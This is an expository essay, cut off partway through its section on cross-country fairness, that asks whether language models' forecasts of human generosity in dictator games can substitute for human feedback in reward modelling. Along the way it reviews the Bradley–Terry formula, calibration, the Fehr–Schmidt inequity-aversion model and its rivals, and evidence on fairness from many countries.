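# Can language models' forecasts of human fairness stand in for human feedback?

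## The dictator game, value learning and simulated raters

In the dictator game, an experiment from behavioural economics, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who must accept the split. Economists and psychologists have run it hundreds of times since the 1980s to measure how much people will give up for somebody else. Researchers have recently begun using it to test language models too. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator games and asked how a population facing each one would choose. On average, GPT-4 forecast that people would give away 42.4% of the money, but the people in the experiments gave 30.6%.

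A gap of twelve points would matter little for forecasting alone, but it could matter more when developers use language models in place of human raters. In that role, a model rates another system's answers, and the system learns from those ratings what people want. A model that overstates human generosity could pass that error on to the system. The error also might not carry over, because forecasting what people do is a different task from rating answers, and several stages of training separate a rating from the finished system's behaviour.

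### The rules of the game

The experimenter hands the dictator an endowment, say ten dollars. The dictator keeps as much as they like and passes the rest to the recipient, which ends the game. The players are usually strangers and play only once. "Giving" means the share of the endowment that the dictator passes on, so a dictator who keeps six dollars out of ten gives 40%.

The recipient in the dictator game cannot respond, so Capraro and colleagues argue that the dictator's choice depends on preferences and not on beliefs about the other player's next move. In the older ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer and leave both players with nothing. Someone who offers four dollars out of ten may care about the other player or may only fear a refusal, and the offer alone doesn't show which. The prisoner's dilemma, where two players each decide whether to cooperate, has a similar problem,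 because a player's choice depends partly on what they expect the other to do.

A player who cared only about money would keep all of it, so giving is evidence of social preferences, meaning preferences over what other people receive as well as what one receives oneself. The Fehr–Schmidt model, which economists often use here, describes one such preference, a dislike of unequal outcomes. The design removes strategic reasons for giving, but a dictator may still hand over three dollars to look decent in front of the experimenter.

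### Learning values from choices

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices or judgements, so that an AI system can pursue it. The motivation is that the goal is hard to write down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and a programmer who tries to list every forbidden shortcut will miss some. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write a good rule for that by hand, but a program can learn to do it from labelled examples, and perhaps could learn to rate outcomes the same way.

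Choices can serve as the examples, though they need interpreting. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version of the project, which is to learn an explicit utility function (a score for every outcome) from human behaviour and then have a machine pursue it better than people could. Its author concedes in the comments that this requires a good model of the mistakes people make. A dictator who keeps all ten dollars may value her own income far above a stranger's, or she may have misread the instructions. A learning system must assume something about how choices follow from values, which researchers call its human model, before it can treat her choice as evidence of what she values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, also points out that people care about much more than they can ever show through their actions,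 so the system must predict the rest from a small sample.

The most familiar practical method related to value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any answer by how much people seem to prefer it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

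The usual way to get from "better" and "worse" to a score is the Bradley–Terry formula. If option A has reward $r_A$ and option B has reward $r_B$, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula from a model of choice that earlier researchers used to study perception and urban travel. Each option has a fixed reward, the rater perceives that reward plus random noise, and the rater picks the option with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. The reward gap can then be calculated from $P$, the observed share of choices that favor A, as $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$.

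Suppose 100 people compare advice to split ten dollars evenly with a stranger against advice to keep nine, and 73 prefer the even split. The reward gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 88 out of 100 people in a second group prefer the even split, the gap is ln(88/12), or about 2. Both groups rank the options in the same order, but in the second group's reward model, the even split outweighs twice as large a loss in some other good quality of an answer.

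Only the differences between reward scores affect the predicted choices, so scores of 1 and 0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a single reward function only once someone fixes the score of one reference option. A rater who scores every option too high by the same amount therefore does no harm, and a bias towards generosity can do harm only by changing how generous options compare with selfish ones.

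### Putting a model in the rater's place

Human raters are slow and expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for one from a leading AI model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add that developers who keep updating a reward model need new ratings each time, which people can't supply quickly. Simulated human feedback, meaning ratings or choices that a model produces in place of people's, is faster and cheaper. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first well-known case, a language model compared pairs of answers against written principles, and its verdicts replaced human labels on harmlessness. Later work that Jiang and colleagues survey found that ratings from models could match or beat human ones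 for training systems in summarisation and dialogue.

So the practice has a decent record, at least on tasks like those, but the kind of error it introduces is a concern. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. This matters because collecting more data reduces noise but not bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer some option. With 100 human ratings, the measured share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 ratings by about half a point. A simulated rater that picks the option 70% of the time will be off by about 10 points whether it gives a hundred ratings or a million.

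### Forecasting, choosing and judging

Researchers studying language models as substitutes for people make three different requests of them, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

In a forecast task, the model estimates how a population will choose. Capraro and colleagues used this task, describing 1,000 people living in a given country and asking the model how many would make each choice, with a margin of error. In a role-play task, the model makes the choice itself, either as a player or as a described person, so it produces a single split of the money rather than a prediction of what people will do. In the third task, the model acts as a simulated rater and judges a choice or an answer as a person would.

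In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models, without knowing which was which, and then rate and rank them. They also had GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, simulate each participant in the same experiment using that person's profile. The simulated participants got the overall ranking of the four models roughly right. But they matched people's individual judgements far less well than people match their own, and they were more influenced by the position in which an answer appeared. The experiment did not concern fairness or money, so it leaves open whether simulated raters overrate generosity.

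The three requests could easily produce different answers from the same model. Developers train chat models to be considerate, so a model might split the ten dollars evenly when it plays but correctly forecast that most people would not. People are no more consistent, since somebody who keeps nine dollars may still prefer an assistant that recommends sharing. A simulated rater that applies a written principle, as in Constitutional AI, may not use any estimate of how generous people are.

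### Four senses of calibration

Calibration is one way to judge whether a model's forecasts are good enough. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), defines it as agreement between the estimated and observed number of events. For forecasts about giving, people might mean four things by the word, and it helps to separate them. The following forecasts for three versions of the game are invented.

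| Version of the game | Observed giving | Forecast giving |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator decides in complete privacy | 20% | 25% ± 2 |
| Standard version | 30% | 30% ± 2 |
| Recipient is a charity | 40% | 35% ± 2 |

The mean forecast is correct, since both columns average 30%. Van Calster and colleagues call this mean calibration and rightly treat it as the least demanding standard, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Here, the forecast for complete privacy is too high and the one for the charity is too low.

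Forecasting the distribution correctly is harder than forecasting the average. Suppose that in the standard version 50 people out of 100 gave nothing, 40 gave half and 10 gave everything, for an average of 30%. A forecast that 40 would give nothing, 60 would give half and none would give everything has the same average but is wrong about all three groups, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many people keep everything.

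Honest error bars are a matter of how well the forecaster's stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. If ± 2 is supposed to hold nine times out of ten, these margins look much too narrow, because two of the three forecasts miss by five points. (The prompt that Capraro and colleagues used asks for "the error" without saying how often the true figure should fall inside it, which makes GPT-4's margins hard to mark right or wrong.)

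The forecasts rank the three conditions correctly, with people giving least in private and most to charity. The ranking would still be correct if every forecast rose by twelve points, to 37%, 42% and 47%, but the mean would be badly off. Medical statisticians don't count ranking as calibration. They call a closely related ability discrimination, and Van Calster and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee accurate risk estimates. Two British models for predicting heart disease were almost equally good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but the one that was, if anything, very slightly better at this overestimated the risk. At the usual threshold for treatment, it would have selected 206 men in every thousand, against 110 for the other.

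### The argument in four premises

Capraro and colleagues themselves connect their result to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, as a case in which a model fails to infer human preferences accurately. They don't spell out how a bad forecast would lead to a badly aligned system. A version of the argument that does so has four premises:

1. Language models overstate altruism. They show an optimism bias, which is to say that they forecast more generosity than people show.
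2. Simulated raters inherit the error, and favour generous options over selfish ones more often than human raters would.
3. The error carries into the learned values, because the reward model fitted to those ratings scores generous outcomes too highly relative to the rest.
4. Nothing corrects the error on the way.

If all four hold, language models are unfit to replace human raters wherever one person's interests compete with another's. The argument fails if any of the four is false, though simulated raters might still be unfit for another reason.

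The 42.4% figure supports the claim that models overstate altruism, but only for one model from 2023 and one game. It is less obvious that the error would carry over to ratings, because asking a model for a forecast is very different from asking it for a rating. An inherited error would affect the learned values only if it favoured some options over others. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus given equally to every option has no effect, but a bias towards generous options widens the gap between them and the rest.

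How easily an error can be corrected also depends on whether it is constant. When a medical model consistently overestimates risk, Van Calster and colleagues suggest that statisticians start by adjusting one number, the model's intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed average. If a language model consistently overestimated generosity by twelve points, the error would be about as easy to correct, provided that someone had collected enough human data to detect it. Correcting an error that varied between countries or versions of the game would require human data from each of them, and the reason for using a simulated rater was to avoid the cost of collecting such data.

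## What people give, and the Fehr–Schmidt model of why

People gave an average of 30.6% in Capraro and colleagues' collection of dictator games. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 treatments, or versions of the experiment, and found a similar average of 28.3%. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of about three decades of research, put typical giving lower, at around 20%. GPT-4's average forecast of 42.4% is too high by about 12 to 22 points, depending on which of these figures is the benchmark.

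Few dictators give the average amount. In Engel's data, about 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. The remaining 42% gave some other amount, usually less than half. A model of giving has to account for the many people who give nothing or exactly half, and also for the many who do neither.

### What changes the amount

Engel's average mixes standard games with many variants, some of which change giving a lot. Dictators give more when the recipient seems deserving, such as a charity, or isn't a complete stranger. In experiments that Bohnet and Frey published in 1999, average giving rose to 52% when dictators could see who their recipient was and learn a little about them. About 40% of those dictators gave more than half.

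Fehr and Charness describe experiments in which dictators kept more if they had won the role in a quiz or earned the money themselves. Dictators also took the recipient's work into account in an experiment by Konow. Pairs earned a joint sum by preparing letters, and the dictators shifted the split towards what the recipient had contributed.

These results make it risky to read a small gift as a sign of selfishness. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) had people invest money at a rate of return set by chance at either two or four, then had them divide what each pair had produced. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of participants thought an equal split was fair, however much each person had invested. Another 38.1% thought the shares should be in proportion to what each person had invested, regardless of the rate of return, and 18.4% thought each person should keep what their own investment had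 produced. Fehr and Charness point out that someone who doesn't share may care a great deal about fairness and believe that sharing would be unfair.

The evidence on anonymity is less clear. In a standard game, the experimenter can often see who gave what. When Hoffman and colleagues hid the choices from the experimenter in the 1990s, giving fell by about half. Later researchers suspected that the elaborate procedure had made some dictators doubt whether the recipient was real, which would have given them a reason to keep the money. Fehr and Charness report that other, similarly secret experiments found only small effects, so the original result probably overstates how much people give because the experimenter is watching.

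People are also generous when the stakes are large. Fehr and Charness cite studies in which people gave up money for others, or to punish unfairness, with as much as $10,000 at stake. The share they give could still fall somewhat as the sums rise.

### The Fehr–Schmidt model

By the 1990s, economists had found that people shared money in the dictator game and turned down unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but that the same sort of people competed in market experiments as if they cared only about money. When several responders compete to accept one offer, for instance, they will take almost nothing. Economists could explain the market results by assuming that everyone is selfish, or the sharing by assuming that everyone is kind, but neither assumption explains both.

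Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that some people are selfish and others are inequity averse, meaning that they dislike unequal outcomes whether they have less than the other person or more. In a game with two players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the player's own money and $x_j$ is the other player's. Alpha is the weight on having less than the other player. If the other player is ahead by six dollars, the formula subtracts six times alpha. If the other player is not ahead, the "max" sets that term to zero. Beta is the weight on having more, and its term works the same way.

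Suppose a player with a beta of 0.25 has eight dollars and the other player has two. Her utility is 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, so being ahead reduces her utility somewhat, but not by much. If she has two dollars, the other player has eight and her alpha is 1, her utility is 2 − 1 × 6 = −4. She would rather they both had nothing, which would give her a utility of 0, so she would turn down such a low offer in the ultimatum game.

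Fehr and Schmidt restrict both weights. Alpha is at least as large as beta, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. Beta is never negative, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but argue that they hardly affect the outcome of the games in question. Beta is also below 1, because somebody with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar. Alpha has no upper limit. A person with an alpha of 4 would pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from somebody richer.

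### The dictator's choice, step by step

Let the endowment be 1 and let $s$ be the share that the dictator gives. The dictator ends up with $1 - s$ and the recipient with $s$. As long as the dictator gives less than half, she is ahead by $1 - 2s$, so only beta matters:

$$U = (1 - s) - \beta(1 - 2s) = (1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)s$$

This is a straight line in $s$ with slope $2\beta - 1$. Giving one more dollar costs the dictator that dollar but narrows the gap by two, because the other player gains what she loses, and the narrower gap is worth $2\beta$ dollars to her. Since the slope is constant, she keeps everything if $\beta$ is below 1/2 and gives until the two of them are equal if it is above 1/2.

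Beyond half, the recipient is ahead by $2s - 1$, and alpha takes over:

$$U = (1 - s) - \alpha(2s - 1) = (1 + \alpha) - (1 + 2\alpha)s$$

The slope is now $-(1 + 2\alpha)$, which is negative for every alpha the model allows. Each extra dollar costs the dictator a dollar and puts her further behind, so nobody gives more than half.

With ten dollars, a dictator whose beta is 0.25 gets a utility of 7.5 from keeping everything and 5 from an even split. If her beta is 0.6, keeping everything gives her 4, so she splits the money evenly. A dictator whose beta is exactly 1/2 gets the same utility from giving any amount up to half.

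In this model, as long as alpha can't be negative, the standard dictator game therefore shows only whether a person's beta is above or below 1/2, and nothing about her alpha.

### The 1999 parameters

Fehr and Schmidt chose values for alpha and beta by working backwards from ultimatum games. The lowest offer a responder will accept reveals alpha, and the size of a proposer's offer gives some information about beta. They settled on an alpha of 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for another 30%, 1 for another 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. For beta, they assumed 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%.

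In the Fehr–Schmidt model, only the 40% of people with a beta of 0.6 give anything in the dictator game, and they give half, so mean giving is 20%. That happens to match Fehr and Charness's typical figure, and it is about eight points below Engel's average. The predicted distribution, with 60% of people giving nothing and 40% giving half, is much further from what people do.

| | Give nothing | Give half | Give everything | Give another amount |
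|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the 1999 parameters | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Forsythe and colleagues' experiment | 20% | 20% | almost none | 60% |
| Andreoni and Miller's experiment | 40% | 40% | almost none | 20% |
| Engel's pooled data | 36% | 17% | 5% | 42% |

Fehr and Schmidt compare their prediction with the two single experiments and concede that the data clearly refute it. Changing the parameters would not help, because the dictator's utility is linear in the share given and so is highest at one end of the range, unless beta is exactly 1/2. They propose letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the lead. If the loss from a lead of $1 - 2s$ is, say, $b(1 - 2s)^2$, the dictator's best choice is $s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{8b}$ when $b$ is above 1/4. A dictator with $b = 0.5$ gives 25%.

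With the curved version, however, nobody gives exactly half, no matter how large $b$ is. To account for the many people who do give half, the model must also keep a straight-line term, and then it needs two numbers to describe each person's dislike of being ahead. This fixes the problem but makes the model less simple, and simplicity was part of its appeal.

### The dispute with Binmore and Shaked

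The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked thought this style of testing was too lenient. In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), they used the work on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should tighten their standards. A central complaint was that Fehr and Schmidt had so much freedom in choosing their parameters that the model's fit to other games was weak evidence that it could predict behavior.

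Fehr and Schmidt's choice of 0.6 for beta might worry somebody because 0.55 would have fitted the ultimatum-game data just as well. In their analysis, anyone with a beta above 0.5 should offer half in that game, so offers can suggest that 40% of people are above 0.5 but can't show how far above. One of the model's most impressive successes is in a public-goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot and can then punish those who paid too little. Cooperation in that experiment depends on players with a beta of at least 0.6, so the success would have disappeared if Fehr and Schmidt had picked 0.55.

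Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that people with a high alpha tend to have a high beta. This was a guess, because nobody had measured both in the same people.

Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in *On Inequity Aversion*, their reply of the same year. They wrote that they had wanted a simple theory that made testable quantitative predictions and that other economists could use inside more complicated models. The 1999 paper had called its comparison across games "rather crude" and had suggested a better one, in which the same people play several games.

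Binmore and Shaked seem right that the 1999 comparisons are weak evidence for the particular parameter values, but this hardly matters for the dictator game. Any beta above 0.5 produces an even split, so the prediction of 20% would be the same with a beta of 0.55 or 0.9. The model also can't explain gifts of 10% or 30%, whatever the parameters.

### Later estimates

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) ran the kind of test Fehr and Schmidt had asked for. They had 72 students play four games and analysed the 61 whose answers were consistent enough to give a clear alpha and beta.

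To get more information about beta than a standard dictator game provides, they gave each dictator 21 choices. In each one, the dictator could either take £20 and leave the recipient nothing, or choose the same amount for both of them. That amount ranged from £0 to £20 across the choices. Someone indifferent between taking the £20 and getting £14 each has a beta of 0.3, because 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 14.

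Fifty-six percent of the students had a beta of 0.5 or more, compared with the 40% that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. If all the students played the standard game and followed the formula, they would give 28% on average, almost exactly what Engel found. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula predicts that 56% of dictators would split evenly and the rest would give nothing, whereas only 17% of the dictators in Engel's data gave exactly half.

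The model did worse at the level of individuals. Alpha and beta were unrelated, and 23 of the 61 students had a beta larger than their alpha, which the model doesn't allow. The model also predicts that all students with a beta above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game, but only 18 out of 33 did. Among those with a lower beta, 11 out of 26 offered half, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

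The public-goods game shows how a model can look right about a group and be wrong about its members. According to the formula, students with a beta below 0.3 should contribute nothing. There were 20 such students, and 17 people contributed nothing, so the totals agree nicely. But 13 of the 20 did contribute, which means that most of the people who kept their money were not the ones the model had picked out. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula captures different motives in different games, and that a person who is strong in one of these motives needn't be strong in another. (In a version of the prisoner's dilemma it went the other way. The model got the total badly wrong, but students with a low beta were somewhat more likely to betray a partner who had cooperated.)

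A sample of 61 students from one British university can't show what people in general are like. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates of alpha and beta from 40 articles. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates, they found an average alpha of 0.47 and an average beta of 0.33, both clearly above zero. They found some hints of selective publication but no compelling evidence of it, and the averages stayed positive when they corrected for it.

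So people do seem to dislike inequality on average, but the more specific assumptions of the 1999 model have less support. Of the 145 estimates of alpha, 57 were zero or below, and alpha exceeded beta in only about 40% of the studies' paired estimates. Beta also varies with the type of game, which suggests that it isn't a fixed trait. Fehr and Charness report from a later version of the meta-analysis that the average beta is 0.39 in dictator experiments and 0.21 in games where the other player can also act.

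It is tempting to put an average beta into the formula and read off average giving, but this doesn't work. If everyone had a beta of 0.33, nobody would give anything. If 60% of people had a beta of 0.55 and the others had zero, the average would still be 0.33 and mean giving would be 30%. Mean giving in this model depends only on how many people are above 1/2. (By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's forecast of 42.4% would put about 85% of them there.)

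The share of people who care about equality also depends on whom researchers ask. Fehr and Charness compare studies that used a test by Kerschbamer, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal split and an alternative that helps or harms the other person. The test classified 29% to 58% of students as selfish and about 7% to 12% as inequality averse. In broad samples of the Danish, German and American populations, it classified 5% to 20% as selfish and 23% to 68% as inequality averse.

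Experimenters have mostly studied students, so their data may make people look more selfish than they are, but the gap is easy to exaggerate. A finding that 5% of Germans are selfish doesn't mean that the other 95% would share, because the test counts people as caring about others if they will make even a small sacrifice. A German with a beta of 0.1 is not selfish by this standard but, if the Fehr–Schmidt formula is right, would still keep the whole endowment in a dictator game.

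### What rival models explain

Some people choose to make others richer than themselves, which the Fehr–Schmidt model can't explain. Charness and Rabin offered students a choice between 400 for each player and an alternative with 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player. Sixty-nine percent chose the alternative. Under the model, someone with a positive alpha should refuse it, because it puts them 350 behind and gains them nothing. In another choice, half the students gave up 25, taking 375 instead of 400, so that the other player would get 750 instead of 400.

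Charness and Rabin's explanation is that people care about how well off the worst-off person is and about the total. With two players, their formula is

$$U_i = (1 - \lambda)x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_i, x_j) + (1 - \delta)(x_i + x_j)\right]$$

Lambda is the weight a person puts on everyone's welfare rather than her own money, and delta divides that weight between the poorer player's payoff and the total payoff. Giving up 25 to give someone else 350 makes sense to a person who cares enough about the total.

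But the formula does no better with the ordinary dictator game. The total there is fixed, so while the recipient has less than the dictator, each dollar given away lowers the dictator's utility by $1 - \lambda$ and raises it by $\lambda\delta$. Both amounts are constant, so the formula again predicts that the dictator gives either nothing or half.

Andreoni and Miller's model does allow for gifts in between. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, treat the other person's money as one more good that the dictator can buy, alongside her own:

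$$U_i = \left[(1 - a)x_i^{\rho} + a x_j^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $a$ is the weight the dictator puts on the other person's money, and $\rho$ describes how willing she is to trade equality for a larger total. When $\rho$ is 1, she values a split by the weighted sum of the two amounts, so she keeps everything if $a$ is below 1/2. When $\rho$ is very negative, she cares almost entirely about whoever has less, so she splits the money evenly. When $\rho$ is close to zero, she gives away a share equal to $a$, so a dictator with $a = 0.6$ gives 60%. The formula can describe all the dictators in Engel's data, including those who give more than half.

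Neither rival model can explain spite. In both, people never mind others having more money, so nobody would reject an ultimatum offer to hurt the proposer. Such rejections were one of the main facts Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain.

Other researchers soon tested which motive matters more. Engelmann and Strobel, working with about 380 economics and business students, concluded that people care about the total amount of money and how much the worst-off person gets, and hardly at all about equality itself. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied that economists are unusual, and showed that people outside economics put substantially more weight on equality. Fehr and Charness, who each helped develop one of the competing models, now report that altruists, who value the other person's money even when that person is ahead, are more common among students, while inequality aversion is more common in the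 wider population.

In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) used a statistical procedure to sort people into types by their choices, rather than fitting a single formula to everyone. They found three types, none of them purely selfish. In one set of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi quote, about 40% of people had an alpha of −0.16 and 47% had an alpha of −0.07. A negative alpha means that they wanted the other person to have more even when that person was already ahead. The other 12% had an alpha of 0.44, which means that they strongly disliked being behind.

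The average alpha across the three types is about −0.04, which fits none of them very well. A researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that people don't care whether others are ahead of them. Anyone who infers what people value from their combined choices could make the same mistake.

### When dictators can take

All of these models assume that people care about how much money each person ends up with. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List tested that assumption with nearly 200 dictators. Both players started with five dollars, and the dictator received five more. In the basic version, the dictator could give away any part of the extra five dollars, and 71% gave something. When the dictator could also take one dollar from the recipient, the share who gave fell to 35%. When the dictator could take all five of the recipient's dollars, only 10%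 gave anything.

This is very hard to reconcile with the Fehr–Schmidt formula. A dictator with ten dollars facing a recipient with five should give $2.50 if her beta is above 1/2, whether or not she could take money instead. A dictator with a lower beta gives nothing and takes as much as the rules allow. Adding the option to take should therefore show how greedy the non-givers are without changing the number of givers.

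Making the formula curved doesn't solve the problem. Someone who prefers giving two dollars to giving nothing can still do either when she is also allowed to take money. If her preferences depend only on the final amounts and don't change, she has no reason to switch to giving nothing.

List's dictators were not simply selfish, either, since many took less than they could have. In the version with a single dollar at stake, selfish players would all have taken it, but not all of the dictators did.

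Other researchers have found the same drop. In one later experiment, the option to take cut the share of givers from about 75% to about 35%. The drop was just as large when the players had first earned their money, so confusion about who owned what can't fully explain it. Engel's meta-analysis had reported no significant effect of the option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, reanalyzed the data and found that the option clearly reduces giving. They confirmed the rest of Engel's results.

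Bardsley (2007), in *Dictator game giving*, ran similar experiments and offers two interpretations. The first is that the experiment itself may prompt people to give. Someone who receives ten dollars in a laboratory and learns that all she can do is give some of it away may well conclude that the experimenter wants to see her give. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. The second is that people may really care about the recipient but judge each option against the others available, so that giving nothing seems mean when it is the least generous option but decent when they could have taken the recipient's money. Bardsley thinks the data favour the first interpretation.

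The demand explanation surely accounts for some of the giving, but it doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well. If dictators were only following hints, many of them should take everything when given the option to take, but a good number hold back. Later experiments found that dictators leave recipients with more when reaching a given outcome requires taking more from them. People seem to mind taking in a way they don't mind failing to give, and a natural explanation is that they are following a norm about what is acceptable.

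When Andreoni and Miller changed how much it cost dictators to give, however, most people's choices were consistent with a single set of preferences, so people do not seem to choose at random. That consistency is lost when the game itself changes, as it was for Blanco and colleagues' students, or when a new option is added. A beta estimated from games in which people can only give may therefore predict their choices in similar games fairly well, but it would be a poor guide to what List's dictators did once they could take a dollar.

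## How fairness preferences differ between countries

Most experiments on giving use students from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. A simulated rater standing in for people elsewhere would have to reproduce both how those people differ from these students and how much they differ from one another.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Around the year 2000, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a public-goods game in 15 small-scale societies, though not every society played all three. The societies included the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania with a strong ethic of sharing, and the Machiguenga, farmers in the Peruvian Amazon who cooperate mostly within the family. The stakes were roughly a day's wage.

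*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reported that people in none of the 15 societies studied behaved like the selfish player of economics textbooks. The groups also differed considerably more than earlier cross-cultural studies had found. People cooperated more in the games if their society traded more in markets and if daily life rewarded working together more. These two factors explained a substantial part of the variation between groups. Individual traits such as age or wealth did not reliably explain how people played.

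These results show how widely fairness preferences can vary, but typical countries probably differ less. The researchers looked for societies with very different ways of making a living, such as the Hadza and the Machiguenga, who differ from each other more than the French and Italians do.

### Do people in poorer countries give more?

Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games found that players in less developed countries gave more than players in rich ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experience of markets made people more generous to strangers.

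*Social preferences across different populations* is a meta-analysis of 144 results from dictator games in 30 countries and 96 from ultimatum games in 29. To keep the results comparable, it excluded games in which the recipient was a charity, the dictator had earned the role or the money was imaginary.

In most Western experiments, people give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, than they offer in the ultimatum game, which suggests that proposers are partly afraid of a refusal. The evidence for this gap was weaker in less developed countries. This held for three measures of development, including the share of people with a bank account.

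Both earlier findings could be right, because people with little experience of markets may offer less when the other player can refuse and give more when that player can't. But weak evidence for a gap doesn't rule one out. If fewer experiments come from poor countries, a real difference there would be harder to detect.

Comparisons between countries are rare. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found 103 meta-analyses in seven journals, only 25 of which considered where the experiments took place. When they reanalysed data from dictator games, they found that a country's individualism score helped predict how its people behaved, even after they accounted for economic development. They also warn against assuming that a person resembles the national average, for example in India, which has many regional cultures.

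### Altruism in 76 countries

The Global Preference Survey asked everyone the same questions, which avoids a problem with meta-analyses, where different people ran the experiments in different ways. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, describe its results for 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup surveyed a representative sample in each country in 2012, typically about 1,000 people.

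Two questions measured altruism. The first asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received €1,000, or a comparable sum in their own currency. The second asked how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The first question counts for 63.5% of the score and the second for 36.5%. Nobody gave away real money, but Falk and colleagues had chosen the questions by testing which ones best predicted choices in experiments with real stakes.

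The regional averages below are in standard deviations from the world mean, so a score of 1 would put someone well above most people.

| Region | Average altruism |
|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | +0.26 |
| South and East Asia | +0.13 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | +0.13 |
| Western Europe | −0.04 |
| South America | −0.05 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.15 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.22 |

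In 80% of country pairs, fairness preferences differ by more than chance would easily explain. But with 1,000 people in each country, even a gap of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation is statistically significant.

Only 12.3% of the variation in altruism is between countries, and the other 87.7% is between people in the same country. The altruism scores of two people from anywhere in the world typically differ by about 1.41 standard deviations (√2), compared with 1.32 (√(2 × 0.877)) for two people from the same country, which is only about 6% less.

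The 12.3% probably somewhat understates how much true preferences vary between countries. People answer survey questions carelessly or differently from one day to the next, and this noise adds to the differences between individuals but mostly cancels out in an average of 1,000 people. Even so, noise would have to account for a very large part of the individual differences for true preferences to vary more between countries than within them.

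The ranking of countries also depends on the survey question. The World Values Survey, another international poll, asks people whether they are like someone who thinks it is important to do something for the good of society. Across the 35 countries with data from both surveys, Falk and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between the answers and their own altruism scores, which could easily be due to chance. A model could therefore reproduce the differences between countries well for one survey and badly for the other.

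### When people accept inequality

Donating to a good cause is different from judging whether a division is fair. Economists study fairness judgements by asking a spectator to divide money between two other people. The spectator keeps none of the money and has no reason to be selfish, so the choice shows what they think is fair. A rater's job is closer to the spectator's than to the dictator's, because a rater who compares two pieces of advice about sharing money usually has none of their own at stake.

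Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used this method to compare Americans with Norwegians. Pairs of workers did a task online. Afterwards, one worker had six dollars and the other had nothing. In one version a lottery decided who got the money, and in another the money went to the more productive worker. Americans left more inequality in place than Norwegians in both versions. Both groups accepted much more inequality when the winner had earned the money.

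The same researchers and Erik Sørensen then ran the experiment in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026, reports the choices of more than 65,000 people. Each spectator could leave the split at $6 and $0, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give both workers $3. In a third version, a lottery again chose the winner, but half of any money the spectator took from the winner disappeared, so an even split left each worker with only $2.

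The researchers measured the remaining inequality as the difference between the two payments divided by their sum:

$$e = \frac{|x - y|}{x + y}$$

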